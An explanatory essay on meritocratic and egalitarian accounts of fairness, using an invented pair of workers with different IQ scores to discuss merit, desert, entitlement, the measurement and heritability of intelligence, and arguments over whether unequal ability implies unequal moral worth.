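# Intelligence, Moral Worth and Desert: Meritocratic and Egalitarian Views of Fairness

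## Test scores, merit, desert and moral worth

In political philosophy, meritocrats and egalitarians disagree about how a society should divide jobs, income and standing among people of unequal ability. Meritocrats hold that jobs and income should follow merit, provided everyone has had an equal opportunity to acquire it. Egalitarians start from equality and ask what, if anything, could justify departing from it. Intelligence is a difficult subject for both because people don't choose the genes or childhood that shape it, yet employers pay a good deal for it.

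Selection by ability and human equality are both old ideas. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meritocracy* (2023), China began to recruit state officials by open examination under the Sui dynasty (581–618), which partly displaced appointment through family influence, and the French Declaration of the Rights of Man and of the Citizen (1789) made every citizen eligible for public positions according to ability. The American Declaration of Independence stated in 1776 that all men are created equal. Most people in modern democracies probably accept some version of both ideas, which seem compatible until someone measures ability with a score.

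An IQ score is a person's result on an intelligence test, on a scale with a population average of 100 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 15. Whether a high or low score reveals anything about a person's worth is a separate question from whether people deserve the advantages that natural talent brings them, and it takes careful wording to keep the two apart. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egalitarianism* opens with much the same pair of questions, about equal moral worth and about whether differences in income are just.

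### What "worth" can mean

A person's "worth" can mean their price, their character or the value of their life. An employer who says a programmer is worth 400 pounds a day is stating a price. Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, thought a person's worth was exactly this, the amount others would give for the use of the person's power, so it varies with their need and judgment. Someone who calls a neighbour a worthy man is judging his character. A nurse who sees a drunk man with a head wound before a surgeon with a sprained wrist goes by how badly each is hurt, because she believes both lives count the same, whatever the two men earn or have done with their lives.

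The nurse's assumption concerns moral worth, the standing that entitles a person to concern and respect. Philosophers sometimes use the same phrase for virtue, which is a different matter. The classic account is Immanuel Kant's, from the late eighteenth century. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Respect* (2003), Kant agreed with Hobbes that human beings have a price if they are considered only as animals that are more or less useful. But a person, a being who can reason about right and wrong, is "exalted above all price" and has dignity. On the usual reading, nobody earns or forfeits this dignity, rank and talent do not affect it, and nothing else of value can replace a person who has it.

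In 1977 the American philosopher Stephen Darwall drew a related distinction between two kinds of respect. Appraisal respect is esteem for the moral quality of someone's character. It comes in degrees, and people withdraw it from a colleague who cheats on his expenses. Recognition respect means giving some fact about a person its proper weight in deciding how to act. That fact may simply be that he is a person, so the dishonest colleague is still owed recognition respect. An IQ score does not fit well with either kind of respect. Admiration for a quick mind is closer to admiration for a fine singing voice. Anyone who infers from a low score that a person matters less is treating moral standing as something that comes in degrees, as admiration does. Kant held that it does not, though philosophers dispute whether he was right and what all human beings might share that could support equal standing.

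### Merit

Merit is a quality that makes someone good at a particular thing. Aristotle argued that better flutes should go to better players, and that noble birth gives nobody a claim to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on meritocracy points out that Albert Einstein had no merit in a conversation about the greatest baseball players. A high IQ score is at most evidence of merit for work that draws on whatever the test measures, so it is of little use in choosing singers for a choir.

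Merit also differs from results. In an example from the same article, Daryl and John apply for a job at a widget factory. Daryl is more skilled, faster, more careful and more pleasant to work with, but the workforce is racist towards people of his race, so he would produce fewer widgets there than John. Daryl still has more merit, so although a manager may have a reason to hire John for the sake of output, that reason is not John's merit.

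The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin once took the opposite view and counted any trait that helps someone do a job better, including skin colour, as merit in that job. He later withdrew this view, writing that a tall player may contribute more on a basketball court, but we do not count height as a merit. Inborn intelligence is unearned, as height is, but it is part of what people have in mind when they call an engineer good. On the plain definition given above, height and inborn intelligence are both merits, but it does not yet follow that people deserve admiration or reward for them.

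The philosopher Norman Daniels separated the question of who merits a job from the question of what the job should pay, a distinction the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desert* discusses. The best candidate for chief surgeon should perhaps get the post, but we would need a separate argument to show that she should earn five times what the porter earns.

### Desert and entitlement

Desert is what a person ought to receive because of some fact about that person, regardless of the rules in force. Claims of desert have the standard form "S deserves M in virtue of B", where S is the person, M is the treatment, and B is the desert base, the fact on which the claim rests. For example, a student deserves a high grade in virtue of having written excellent work, even if her college caps every grade at a C.

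Most disputes about desert are about its basis, the fact that makes a person deserving. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desert* describes an employee who works hard, produces a lot, is loyal to the firm and needs money because of illness in the family. Everyone might agree that he deserves a raise but disagree about which of these facts makes him deserve it. The philosopher Michael Boylan imagined two people working on puzzles. One receives a puzzle that is 80 percent complete and finishes it, while the other starts from nothing and completes 80 percent. People commonly give the credit to the one who finished, although he did a quarter as much of the puzzle as the other.

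A desert base must be a fact about the person, which is why nobody deserves prison for someone else's crime. Several philosophers add that the person must be responsible for that fact. If they are right, a natural gift cannot be a desert base on its own. The usual counterexamples are cases like that of diners poisoned by a careless restaurant, who deserve compensation although they did nothing to bring the poisoning about. Such cases do count against a general responsibility requirement, but the diners suffered a harm, and it is much less clear that the same reasoning supports a claim of desert for someone who has had a windfall.

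People often use "merit" and "desert" interchangeably, and philosophers disagree about how the two differ. Jeppe von Platz uses "desert" for an agent's character and "merit" for what the character achieves, while John Lucas reverses the two. David Miller, a political theorist, follows what he takes to be ordinary speech, in which people merit things for their admirable qualities and deserve things for results they are responsible for. On that usage, a man born handsome merits admiration for his looks but does not deserve it.

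Entitlement is what a person may claim under rules, or by fair acquisition and exchange, whether or not they deserve it. A customer whose new kettle fails under guarantee is entitled to a refund, whatever his character. A person can also be entitled to something without deserving it, or the reverse. A rich, vicious grandson who was never civil to his grandfather is entitled to the whole fortune if a valid will leaves it to him, but he does not deserve it. A racing driver who leads all the way, then hits debris and crashes just short of the line, has no entitlement to the trophy even though he deserved to win.

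The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on meritocracy also describes a footrace whose rules give every blonde runner a ten-second head start. A blonde narrowly beats a brunette, so the rules entitle the blonde to the medal. If justice means giving people what they deserve, the brunette should get the medal because she ran faster, and the organisers should change the rules. A libertarian, for whom justice is mainly a matter of free agreement, would let the blonde keep the medal, provided that all the runners chose to enter and nobody misled them about the head start.

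A mismatch between desert and entitlement does not always mean that the rules are bad. Joel Feinberg, whose essay "Justice and Personal Desert" shaped most later work on the subject, considered a race in which the fastest runner loses because of an injury. He thought the medal should still go to whoever crosses the line first. According to a study of the essay by Babcock, a former editor at Libertarianism.org, Feinberg held that desert is always a reason to give someone a thing, though not always a conclusive one, and that entitlement usually outweighs it.

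The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick took over Feinberg's pair of terms but gave entitlement a more demanding meaning. In the ordinary sense, a dictator whose own laws let him seize a farm is entitled to the farm. For Nozick, entitlement depends on whether people got what they hold through just acquisition or just transfer, so the dictator is not entitled to the farm. Libertarians use Nozick's sense when they say that someone is entitled to her earnings.

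### Ada and Ben

Suppose two workers, Ada and Ben, work the same hours with equal diligence. Ada has an IQ of 130, two standard deviations above the average, and Ben has an IQ of 85, one below it. They differ only in natural talent, the part of a person's ability that comes from genes and not from upbringing, schooling or effort. The example is invented because real people never differ in natural talent alone. Ada's work yields 60 a day in a demanding job and 30 in an easy one. Ben's work yields 30.

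Ada's score of 130 does not by itself establish what she should be paid or how much moral worth she has. It is evidence of merit in the demanding job only if the job draws on what the test measures. Her merit makes her deserving only if people can deserve rewards for abilities they did nothing to acquire, and what she deserves is what she is entitled to only if the rules on pay do what desert requires. Her ability gives her greater moral worth than Ben only if moral standing comes in degrees and rises with ability. Equal worth does not by itself justify equal pay either, because treating people as equals is not obviously the same as treating them alike. Parents can let an older child stay up later without loving the younger one less.

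Three schemes of pay are on offer.

| Scheme | Ada's job | Ada gets | Ben gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal pay | easy | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Modest premium | demanding | 50 | 40 | 90 |
| Pay by contribution | demanding | 60 | 30 | 90 |

Under equal pay, Ada takes the easy job because the demanding one pays her no more. Under the modest premium, she takes the demanding job, and 10 of the 60 she produces goes to Ben. Under pay by contribution, each keeps what they produce.

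Economists and philosophers have a vocabulary for comparing such outcomes, which Cohen (1995), in *The Pareto Argument for Inequality*, sets out. One state is strongly Pareto-superior to another if it leaves everyone better off, and weakly Pareto-superior if it leaves someone better off and nobody worse off. Judged by income, the modest premium is strongly superior to equal pay, and pay by contribution is weakly superior to it, because Ada gains 30 and Ben loses nothing. Neither of the two unequal schemes is superior to the other: a move between them takes 10 from one worker and gives it to the other. Anyone who prefers equal pay therefore has to explain why it is better for both workers to have no more than 30, and anyone who rejects it still has to decide who should have the disputed 10. (Income is not the whole of how well off Ada is, since her job under the unequal schemes is a harder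 one. Cohen makes a good deal of that omission in other people's arguments.)

The table omits a fourth outcome, in which Ada does the demanding job and shares the proceeds equally, leaving her and Ben with 45 each. The example stipulates that she will not do this. G. A. Cohen, an egalitarian philosopher at Oxford, spent years asking whether people in her position should. *Lewd and Prude, the Scalpel or the Hoe* (Holbo, 2009) retells his own example, in which a woman could be a doctor or a gardener, would rather garden, and will become a doctor only if she is paid 50,000 pounds instead of 20,000. Cohen thought she ought to be a doctor for 20,000, provided it would still be a good life for her, but he did not propose to force her.

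Desert alone does not determine which scheme is fair either, because the answer depends on what makes a person deserving. Aristotle held that shares should be proportional to merit. If merit is measured by contribution, Ada, who produces twice what Ben does, should get 60 of the 90 and Ben 30. If it is measured by effort, which is the same for both in this example, they should get 45 each. Feinberg thought income could be deserved only as compensation for burdens, so on his account Ada could deserve extra only to the extent that her demanding job is more unpleasant or wearing than Ben's.

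Ada's talent could be compared to either runner's advantage, so the footrace does not settle the matter. Her talent might be like the blonde runner's ten seconds, which she was given before the start, or like the brunette's speed, which presumably also owed something to the body she was born with but which nobody holds against her. Much of the dispute over natural talent is about which of these it resembles.

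The discussion below addresses two questions, whether the 45-point gap between Ada and Ben shows a gap in their moral worth and which division of what they produce is fair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egalitarianism* (2025) reports that most contemporary political theorists accept some version of equal moral worth, so they disagree mainly about the second question.

Meritocrats answer that pay should follow merit against a background of equal opportunity, which favours pay by contribution if contribution is the right measure of merit. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls argued that income inequalities are just only if they most benefit the least advantaged. Of the three schemes, the modest premium gives Ben the most. Luck egalitarians hold that inequalities are unfair when they come from brute luck, meaning luck that does not result from a gamble the person chose to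 take, and acceptable when they come from responsible choice. Relational egalitarians care first about whether Ada and Ben stand as equals, and about the division of income mainly as it affects that. Libertarians hold that Ada may keep whatever others freely pay her, whether or not she deserves it.

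## What intelligence tests measure and how far the differences are innate

Ada's 130 and Ben's 85 are places in a ranking of the whole population. The first widely used intelligence test was meant only to show which children needed special teaching. In 1904 the French government set up a commission on schoolchildren who could not follow ordinary lessons. One of its members, the psychologist Alfred Binet, wanted a fairer way of finding them than a teacher's opinion, and in 1905 he and Théodore Simon, a doctor, published thirty short tasks in order of difficulty. Binet criticized the "brutal pessimism" of people who thought a poor result fixed what a child could become, and he devised exercises to improve children's attention and memory. American psychologists later adapted his tasks, began to use them to rank adults as well as children, and often took the results for a measure of inborn capacity.

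### Building and scoring a test

Test writers today use many kinds of question, such as word meanings, number series, patterns with a missing piece and lists of digits to repeat backwards. They try the questions out and drop those that fail to separate people who do well on the rest from people who do badly. Then they give the test to a large sample representative of each age group, and convert a person's rank in that sample into an IQ score, on a scale where scores form a bell curve. Ada's 130 puts her ahead of about 98 percent of people her age, and Ben's 85 puts him ahead of about 16 percent. Unlike a scale of weight, the IQ scale has no true zero, so it makes no sense to say that Ada is 50 percent more intelligent than Ben.

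A single number can stand for such a mixed set of tasks because people who do well on one tend to do well on the others. The English psychologist Charles Spearman reported this pattern in 1904. John Carroll later found it throughout 460 data sets (Strenze 2015, *Intelligence and socioeconomic success*). Spearman explained it by a general factor, or *g*, the underlying quantity that best accounts for the correlations among the tasks. He thought of *g* as a kind of mental energy.

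The correlations are well established, but the energy is a guess about their cause. Godfrey Thomson, another British psychologist, showed in 1916 that the same pattern would appear if each task drew on a large random selection of small, unrelated mental processes, because any two tasks would then share some of them. A safe and stimulating childhood could also produce the pattern by preparing people for every kind of task. An IQ score can be a good estimate of *g* even if nobody knows which of these explanations is right.

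People mostly keep their rank on intelligence tests as they age. Breit, Scherrer and colleagues (2023), in *The Stability of Cognitive Abilities*, pooled studies that tested the same people more than once and found an average correlation of 0.77 between earlier and later scores. The studies numbered 205 and covered more than 87,000 people, according to the British magazine The Psychologist. Scores were unstable in preschool children and highly stable from late adolescence, and the correlation fell as the interval between tests grew. Even so, *Developmental changes in high cognitive ability children* reports correlations between 0.73 and 0.78 for Scottish people tested at 11 and again after 70.

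Scores this stable can still change. If a large group of people scored 130 and the correlation with their next score was 0.77, they would average about 123 the second time. Some would have been lucky with the questions the first time, and others would have declined relative to their peers since then.

### What scores predict

A correlation measures how closely two quantities go together, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no straight-line relationship. Its square is the share of the variance in one quantity that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so IQ scores, which have a standard deviation of 15, have a variance of 225. A correlation of 0.3 accounts for 9 percent of the variance.

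In 2007 the Estonian sociologist Strenze pooled longitudinal studies of intelligence and later success. Test scores correlated 0.56 with people's later education (84,828 people), 0.43 with the status of their occupation (72,290 people) and 0.20 with their income (58,758 people). Parents' income also correlated 0.20 with a person's own income.

Evidence on the link between intelligence test scores and job performance has changed a good deal in recent years. For a long time the standard figure for the correlation was 0.51, from a 1998 summary by the American psychologists Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. They had adjusted the raw correlations upwards for range restriction. If a firm hires only people with high scores, its staff differ little in their scores, so the link between scores and performance looks weaker among them than it would among all the applicants.

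In *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2022), Sackett, Zhang and colleagues showed that the usual correction for the narrower spread of test scores among people hired was often far too large. If a firm hires the top half of applicants on the test itself, the spread shrinks to 0.60 of what it was, and a correction of 67 percent is right. If it hires on something else, such as an interview, the spread hardly changes, and the correction should generally be below 10 percent. Researchers had taken the large correction from studies of applicants and applied it to every study, although about 80 percent of the studies had tested existing employees, whom firms had almost certainly not hired on that test. In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023), Sackett, Zhang and colleagues put the corrected correlation with job performance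 at 0.31 for general mental ability and 0.42 for structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same planned questions.

Studies from this century give a still lower figure. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2023) covers 153 samples and 40,740 people, with an average correlation of 0.16 before correction and 0.22 after. *Response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection* defends the older corrections for existing employees and rejects the claim that ability tests predict much less than psychologists had thought. But a correction would have to more than triple the raw 0.16 to bring it back to 0.51, which seems hard to justify.

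| Outcome | Correlation with score | Variance accounted for |
|---|---|---|
| Education | 0.56 | 31% |
| Occupation | 0.43 | 18% |
| Job performance, 1998 estimate | 0.51 | 26% |
| Job performance, 2022 estimate | 0.31 | 10% |
| Job performance, studies since 2000 | 0.22 | 5% |
| Income | 0.20 | 4% |

Ada's and Ben's scores are three standard deviations apart, a very large gap. Suppose that two people with these scores hold the same job, and that both scores and performance follow the bell curve. If the correlation between scores and performance is 0.51, the person with Ben's score would do the job better about one time in ten. At 0.31, the figure is about one in four, and at 0.22 it is nearly one in three. An employer who knew only their scores would be sensible to choose Ada, but the scores are a rough guide to merit. The example assumes that Ada produces twice as much as Ben, which no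 one could infer from their scores alone.

The philosophers Ned Block and Gerald Dworkin, who edited the collection *The IQ Controversy* (1976), doubted that such correlations reveal an ability inside the person. Strenze describes two explanations associated with their criticism. One is that the tests measure social advantage, which helps the children of prosperous and educated parents do well both on the tests and later at work. The other is that the scores themselves bring success, because colleges and employers use tests to select people.

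Social advantage cannot fully explain why test scores predict success. If scores only reflected family background, background would predict success better than scores do, and it doesn't. Scores also predict success among people whose parents had similar education, occupations and incomes, though family background has an effect of its own. The idea that scores lead to success because colleges and employers use them to select people is harder to assess. American colleges have relied heavily on the SAT and ACT, admission tests that correlate strongly with IQ scores, but Strenze knew of only one published study that had tested the idea directly. To the extent that it is true, a high score helps people get admitted and hired whether or not they go on to do better work.

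### Heritability

Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait, within one population in one range of environments, that goes with genetic differences. If genes and environments vary independently of each other, the formula is

heritability = genetic variance ÷ (genetic variance + environmental variance)

"Environmental" here covers everything that is not genetic, including illness, chance and errors in the test.

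Suppose that the variance of 225 splits evenly, with 112.5 from genes and 112.5 from environment. Heritability is then 112.5 ÷ 225, or 0.5. Now suppose that the country improves its worst schools and poorest homes until the environmental part halves to 56.25. The total variance falls to 168.75, which lowers the standard deviation of scores from 15 to 13, and heritability rises to 112.5 ÷ 168.75, or 0.67. Nobody's genes have changed, but the genetic differences are now a larger part of a smaller total. High heritability therefore does not prove that reform has failed or would fail, and it may even be a result of reform.

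Heritability describes a population, so no one can work out the heritability of one person's score. If heritability is 0.5 and the effects of genes and environment simply add up, people who score 130 owe, on average, 15 of their 30 points above the mean to genes. Some of them owe nearly all 30 to genes, while others have ordinary genes and an unusually good upbringing.

Block (1996), in *How Heritability Misleads about Race*, uses two examples to distinguish heritability from what most people mean by "genetic". Human genes produce five fingers on each hand in any normal environment, so the number of fingers is genetically determined, but its heritability is very low because nearly all the variation comes from accidents and problems during pregnancy. Wearing earrings was highly heritable when only women wore them, because it correlated closely with a difference in chromosomes, although no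 gene makes anyone wear earrings.

A child's surroundings can be heritable in the same way. If musical talent is heritable and parents pay for more lessons when a child shows talent, the number of music lessons is heritable too. Some of what is counted as genetic in the formula may therefore come through the lessons, books and encouragement that other people provide in response to the child's talent. Block concludes that IQ is highly heritable but not genetically determined, because it responds strongly to differences between ordinary environments.

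### Current estimates

Estimates of the heritability of intelligence run from about 0.2 to 0.8, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in method. The oldest common method compares identical twins, who share all their genes, with fraternal twins, who on average share half of those that vary. The simplest calculation doubles the difference between the correlations of the two groups' scores. If identical twins' scores correlate 0.8 and fraternal twins' scores 0.5, heritability is 2 × 0.3, or 0.6. *Imputation of fluid intelligence scores reduces ascertainment bias and increases power* (van den Berg, Malawsky and colleagues, 2026) cites a range of 0.6 to 0.8 from work on twins and siblings. The calculation assumes that identical twins do not grow up in more similar conditions than fraternal twins in ways that affect their scores. If they do, it counts some of the effect of environment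 as genetic.

Geneticists can now estimate heritability without studying twins. *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes* (Wainschtein, Zhang et al., 2026) used the whole genomes of 347,630 unrelated people in the UK Biobank, a British health database, to measure how far people who were slightly more alike genetically were also more alike in 34 traits. It estimated a heritability of 0.33 for fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, while comparisons among relatives in the same database gave 0.41. A laboratory study can test a few hundred people thoroughly, but these methods need too many participants for that. The Biobank test had 13 or 14 questions, and van den Berg and colleagues found that people's scores on two occasions correlated at only about 0.6.

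A noisy test lowers heritability estimates because the noise counts as environment. Dividing 0.33 by a reliability of 0.6 gives 0.55, the corrected figure that Astral Codex Ten's *The Good News Is That One Side Has Definitively Won* reports from commentators who favour high estimates. Other errors raise the estimates. In Britain, for example, genes vary slightly by region, and so do schools and incomes. The Infinitesimal's *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered*, an essay by the geneticist Sasha Gusev, points out that the estimates for education and fluid intelligence fell from between 48 and 61 percent to between 32 and 34 percent when Wainschtein and colleagues adjusted for ancestry and birthplace. The adjustment made almost no difference for height. Gusev thinks that twin studies overstate heritability about twofold on average across traits, but he also says that nobody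 knows whether the adjustment for geography went too far or not far enough.

Comparisons within families can avoid this difficulty. Chance determines which half of a parent's genes a child receives, so it doesn't depend on the family's region or wealth. Using 4,749 sets of two parents and a child, van den Berg and colleagues estimated that common genetic variants acting directly on the child accounted for 0.21 of the variance on the Biobank's first test, close to the 0.23 they found in the population at large. The family estimate has a large standard error (0.094), and it leaves out rare variants, so it is closer to a lower bound than an estimate of the total. In *Three Promising Directions in the Study of Intelligence With Genetic Methods*, Lee and Morris (2025) argue that because genetic results hold up within families, there is good reason to think some of the effects are causal. A different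 family method, which compares siblings who by chance share more or less of their DNA, has given an estimate of 0.75 for IQ, according to Astral Codex Ten, though from one imprecise study.

Results in this field have always depended heavily on the choice of model. In *Mysteries of the Meritocracy*, written for Block and Dworkin's collection, the economist Arthur Goldberger (1974) reexamined a 1928 study of 214 Californian foster children that Richard Herrnstein, a Harvard psychologist, had cited as evidence for a heritability of about 0.8. One geneticist's published analysis of the data did give 0.81, but it attributed to heredity everything that a single index of the home's culture left unexplained. When Goldberger used more information about the home, the same formula gave 0.68. A second model published by the same geneticist gave 0.49. The foster families were also mostly well off, so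 the children's homes differed less than homes in the country as a whole, which left less room for environment to affect the results.

A reasonable guess for the heritability of a well-measured adult score in a rich country is about 0.5, though 0.3 or 0.7 would not be very surprising. Heritability also varies with age. Block cites figures of under 0.2 in infancy, about 0.3 in childhood, 0.5 in adolescence and 0.8 in one group of older Swedish twins. He suggests that adults in industrial countries live in more similar surroundings than children do, which would raise heritability just as the school reform did in the worked example.

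### Differences between groups and between generations

Heritability within a group does not by itself explain why two groups differ. The geneticist Richard Lewontin illustrated this in 1970 with a bag of ordinary, genetically varied seed corn. If one handful is grown in a uniformly rich solution and another in a uniformly poor one, every difference in height within each tray comes from the seeds, so heritability there is 100 percent. The plants in the poor solution are shorter on average, and that difference comes entirely from the solution.

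Block uses the example against Herrnstein and Charles Murray's *The Bell Curve* (1994), which estimated the heritability of IQ among white Americans at 60 percent and described it as very likely that genes contributed to the 15-point gap between the average scores of white and Black Americans. He adds that people who ask how much of the gap is genetic already assume that any genetic difference favors the higher-scoring group. A group with a much worse environment could score lower even if its genes for IQ were equal or better.

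The philosopher Neven Sesardic (2000) replied in *Philosophy of Science that Ignores Science* that hardly anyone had made the argument this criticism targets. The corn example refutes the claim that high heritability within groups proves a genetic difference between them, but not the claim that high heritability, together with further evidence, makes such a difference probable. According to Sesardic, Arthur Jensen, the psychologist whose 1969 article started the modern dispute, made only the second claim. Jensen thought that high heritability limited which environmental explanations could work, and he then tried to show from data that none of the proposed ones did. Sesardic takes no side on whether Jensen's conclusion was true.

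He seems to be right about the logic, so the corn example cannot settle the matter alone. But Jensen's argument works by elimination, which requires knowing what in the environment can raise or lower scores, and we know little about that. Average scores rose by about three points a decade through much of the twentieth century, a trend known as the Flynn effect after the political scientist James Flynn. Block reports that in the Netherlands the average rose 21 points between 1952 and 1982, on a test of abstract patterns that the country gave to every 18-year-old who passed a military medical. A population's genes do not change that much in thirty years, and nobody could identify the cause. When an unknown environmental cause has raised a whole country's average by 21 points, it is hard to be confident of having ruled out every environmental explanation of a 15-point gap.

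The Dutch rise is compatible with high heritability, which concerns only the differences between people's scores. If every young man's environment had improved by the same amount, all the scores would have risen together and the differences would have stayed the same. The rise is hidden because psychologists reset the average to 100 whenever they revise a test. A Dutch recruit with Ben's score of 85 in 1982 would have scored about 106 by the standards of 1952, better than most of his father's generation.

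So a test score is only partly innate. A real gap of 45 points, unlike the invented one between Ada and Ben, would almost certainly be due in part to differences in home and schooling, and a little to luck on the day. The share of score differences associated with genes also depends on how unequal people's environments are.

Intelligence tests and heritability estimates do not measure moral worth. Psychologists can check a test against grades, earnings and supervisors' ratings, but they have no independent record of how much each person matters. Showing that one person's life counts for more than another's would take a moral argument, not a better test or a more exact heritability estimate.

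## Whether unequal ability means unequal moral worth

One moral argument for ranking people starts from the common belief that a human being matters more than a rat. The usual explanation is that people can reason, think about what is right and decide how to live, and rats can't. But some people do these things better than others. If these abilities put human beings above rats, it is not obvious why people who have more of them don't rank above people who have less.

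Few of the philosophers who press this argument want to rank people. The utilitarian Peter Singer raised it in the 1970s on behalf of animals. Arneson's *What, If Anything, Renders All Humans Morally Equal?* (1999) worked out Singer's challenge in detail, though Arneson thinks we rightly shun people who deny human equality. Pojman's *A Critique of Contemporary Egalitarianism* (1991) argued that no secular theory had met the challenge, and that equal worth makes sense if human beings get their worth from God.

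### The argument from degrees of rational capacity

Put together from Arneson and Pojman, the argument runs like this:

1. Persons have moral worth, and more of it than other animals, because of their rational capacity, the ability to recognise good reasons (moral ones included) and act on them.
2. If a valuable property gives its owners their worth, then, other things equal, an owner with more of the property has more worth.
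3. Persons have rational capacity in different degrees.
4. So, other things equal, persons have different degrees of moral worth.

The conclusion is about standing, not virtue. Someone who accepts it need not think that clever people behave any better than others.

Anyone who rejects the first premise needs another explanation of why people matter more than rats. The explanation seems to be some capacity that people have, rather than the fact that they are human. Arneson asks us to imagine aliens who look like green slime but reason and plan as we do. It would be wrong to mistreat them just because they belong to another species. The relevant capacity can't be the capacity to feel pain, because rats feel pain too.

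Arneson defends the second premise with a comparison to height. Suppose that tall people ranked above short people, and that everyone over six feet belonged to the top class. If being taller is better, someone of six feet six should rank above someone who only just qualifies, unless there is a reason not to rank them that way. Kirby (2024), in *The Problem of Basic Equality*, borrows Arneson's phrase "pressure of reason" for this presumption. Egalitarians can overturn it, but the burden of proof is on them. Pojman's "other things equal" allows for cases in which one good crowds out another, or in which people use their reason for evil.

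The classic reason to doubt the third premise comes from Kant. By his own account, he despised ignorant people until he read Rousseau and learned to honour them. He came to think that human dignity rests on moral freedom, the power to choose one's own ends and judge them by what morality requires, and that even the most ordinary person has this power. If it is all or nothing, like being over eighteen, Ada's quicker mind makes her better at using it but does not give her more of it.

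Arneson replies by imagining a creature that makes only three choices in its life, one each decade, and chooses lunch every time. It has the bare power to set an end, but hardly anyone would call it a person for that reason. We care about the ability to weigh complicated considerations and choose sensible ends at a reasonable pace, and people have this ability to different degrees. A Kantian could instead base worth on the resolve to do what one thinks right, however badly one judges it. But resolve varies too. Some people do their duty easily and others struggle, partly because of their genes and upbringing, and Arneson suspects that even the ability to try differs from person to person. Resolve also isn't always good, because a man whose conscience is always wrong does less harm if he is too weak to follow it.

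The argument looks sound to me as far as the third premise. Its conclusion would not have troubled Plato or Aristotle. Pojman recalls that Plato wanted to sort children by ability, as if some had souls of gold and others of iron, and that Aristotle thought some people were slaves by nature. Both inferred a right to rule from superior reason, but that step needs its own argument. Kirby (2017), in *Two Concepts of Basic Equality*, separates equal worth, meaning that each person's good matters equally, from equal authority, meaning that nobody is born subject to anyone else's command. Greater worth need not bring authority, since we can value one painting above another without thinking it has any authority over the other. Still, differences in reasoning ability also challenge equal authority. If being able to reason gives Ben the right to run his own life, a sceptic will ask why Ada's greater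 ability does not give her a stronger right to run hers, or some say in his.

### Vlastos and Williams: worth apart from merit

In "Justice and Equality" (1962), Gregory Vlastos, a scholar of Greek philosophy, argued that human worth does not depend on merit and, unlike merit, is the same for everyone. He imagined a visitor from a planet where people's rights depend on their merits. The visitor learns that the New York police are spending heavily to guard a man threatened by gangsters and assumes that the man must be remarkable, but he is an ordinary person. Vlastos also argued that a father whose affection rose and fell with his daughter's school reports would not really love her.

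These examples show that we already treat people as having a worth that does not depend on their merit, and that a society which stopped doing so would seem very strange to us. They do not show that we are right. Kirby's 2024 paper lists Vlastos among the philosophers who rest equality on humanity itself, and the green aliens are a problem for that view. Cupit (2000), in *The Basis of Equality*, adds that sharing a nature does not make things equal. All carrots are carrots, but nobody thinks this makes them equals in any important way. Saying that people are "equally human" does not help much. If humanity comes in degrees, someone has to show that we all have the same amount, and if it does not, "equally" adds nothing to "human".

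In "The Idea of Equality", also from 1962, Bernard Williams tried to give the word "human" some content. People feel pain and affection, and they want their projects to succeed and suffer when those projects fail. Williams thought that we owe each person "an effort at identification", an attempt to see the world as that person sees it. A history of technology would leave out a man who spent his life on a machine that could never have worked, but the machine's worthlessness has no bearing on what it was like to be him and to want it to work so badly. An IQ score, like the label "failed inventor", may be quite accurate and still leave out how Ben's life matters to him.

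Christiano, in *Rationality, Equal Status and Egalitarianism*, grants that we can take up another person's point of view but asks why we ought to, and why we should then want that person's life to go well. A swindler is good at seeing things from his victim's side. Someone who takes up a racist's point of view will find hatred there, which gives nobody a reason to help the racist act on it. Christiano concludes that we need some reason to take a person's point of view seriously, and that the only possible reason is that the person already has worth. I think he is right that Williams does not prove equality. Williams describes well what respect for Ben would involve, but a sceptic could accept that whole description and still hold that Ada's point of view deserves more respect.

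### Singer: equal consideration of interests

Singer himself drops rational capacity as the source of moral standing. He holds that things can go well or badly for any being that can have experiences, so any such being can have interests, and the same interest counts the same whoever has it. Arneson points out that on this view, if we had to give a toothache to a child or a slightly worse one to a young rat, we should spare the rat, other things equal. Most people find this absurd, but Singer puts little trust in common opinion. He can still prefer the child in many conflicts, because children have interests that rats lack, such as learning arithmetic.

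At first the principle gives attractive results for Ada and Ben, since their toothaches, their hunger and their fear of dying alone count the same. But the reason for putting the child ahead of the rat causes a problem. If a child's interest in arithmetic outweighs anything a rat might want because it is richer and more complex, then a genius may have richer and more complex interests than an ordinary person, and those would get more weight too. How much more depends on what makes a life go well. The principle is thoroughly egalitarian if only pleasure matters and pleasures differ only in amount, but most people's interests will count for little if the highest intellectual achievements greatly outweigh every other satisfaction.

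In the early twentieth century, the Oxford philosopher and clergyman Hastings Rashdall accepted that one person's good should count for as much as the *like* good of anyone else. Kirby's 2017 paper quotes him as inferring that individuals or races with higher capacities have a right to more than equal consideration. According to Sagar (2017), in *Back to basics*, Rashdall was prepared to see countless Chinese and Black people sacrificed in defence of the "higher" races. Singer would reject this with disgust, and he could point out that Rashdall was wrong about the facts. But Rashdall could accept the formula of equal consideration and still rank people, because his theory of what makes a life good favoured people like himself.

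Arneson once thought it a weakness of utilitarianism, the view that we should bring about as much well-being as possible, that it guarantees human equality only by counting everyone's satisfactions alike. After failing to find a better basis for equality elsewhere, he came to see some merit in this. A utilitarian does not have to explain why all persons have the same standing, because she adds up satisfactions without asking whose they are. Other views do need that explanation. For example, if we think that helping people matters more the worse off they are, we are comparing whole persons and assuming that each counts equally.

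### Rawls: the range property

Rawls challenged the second premise, that having more of the capacity brings more worth. He argued that the capacity can matter as what he called a range property, which everything within a certain range has equally. Some points inside a circle are nearer the centre than others, but all of them are equally inside it. Sagar, a British political theorist, gives the example of a man in San Francisco and a man who has just crossed the border from Oregon, who are equally in California. Rawls thought we owe equal justice to people who have, to a certain minimum degree, a sense of justice and the ability to form a conception of a good life. People differ a good deal in these abilities above the minimum, but the differences do not affect their basic rights.

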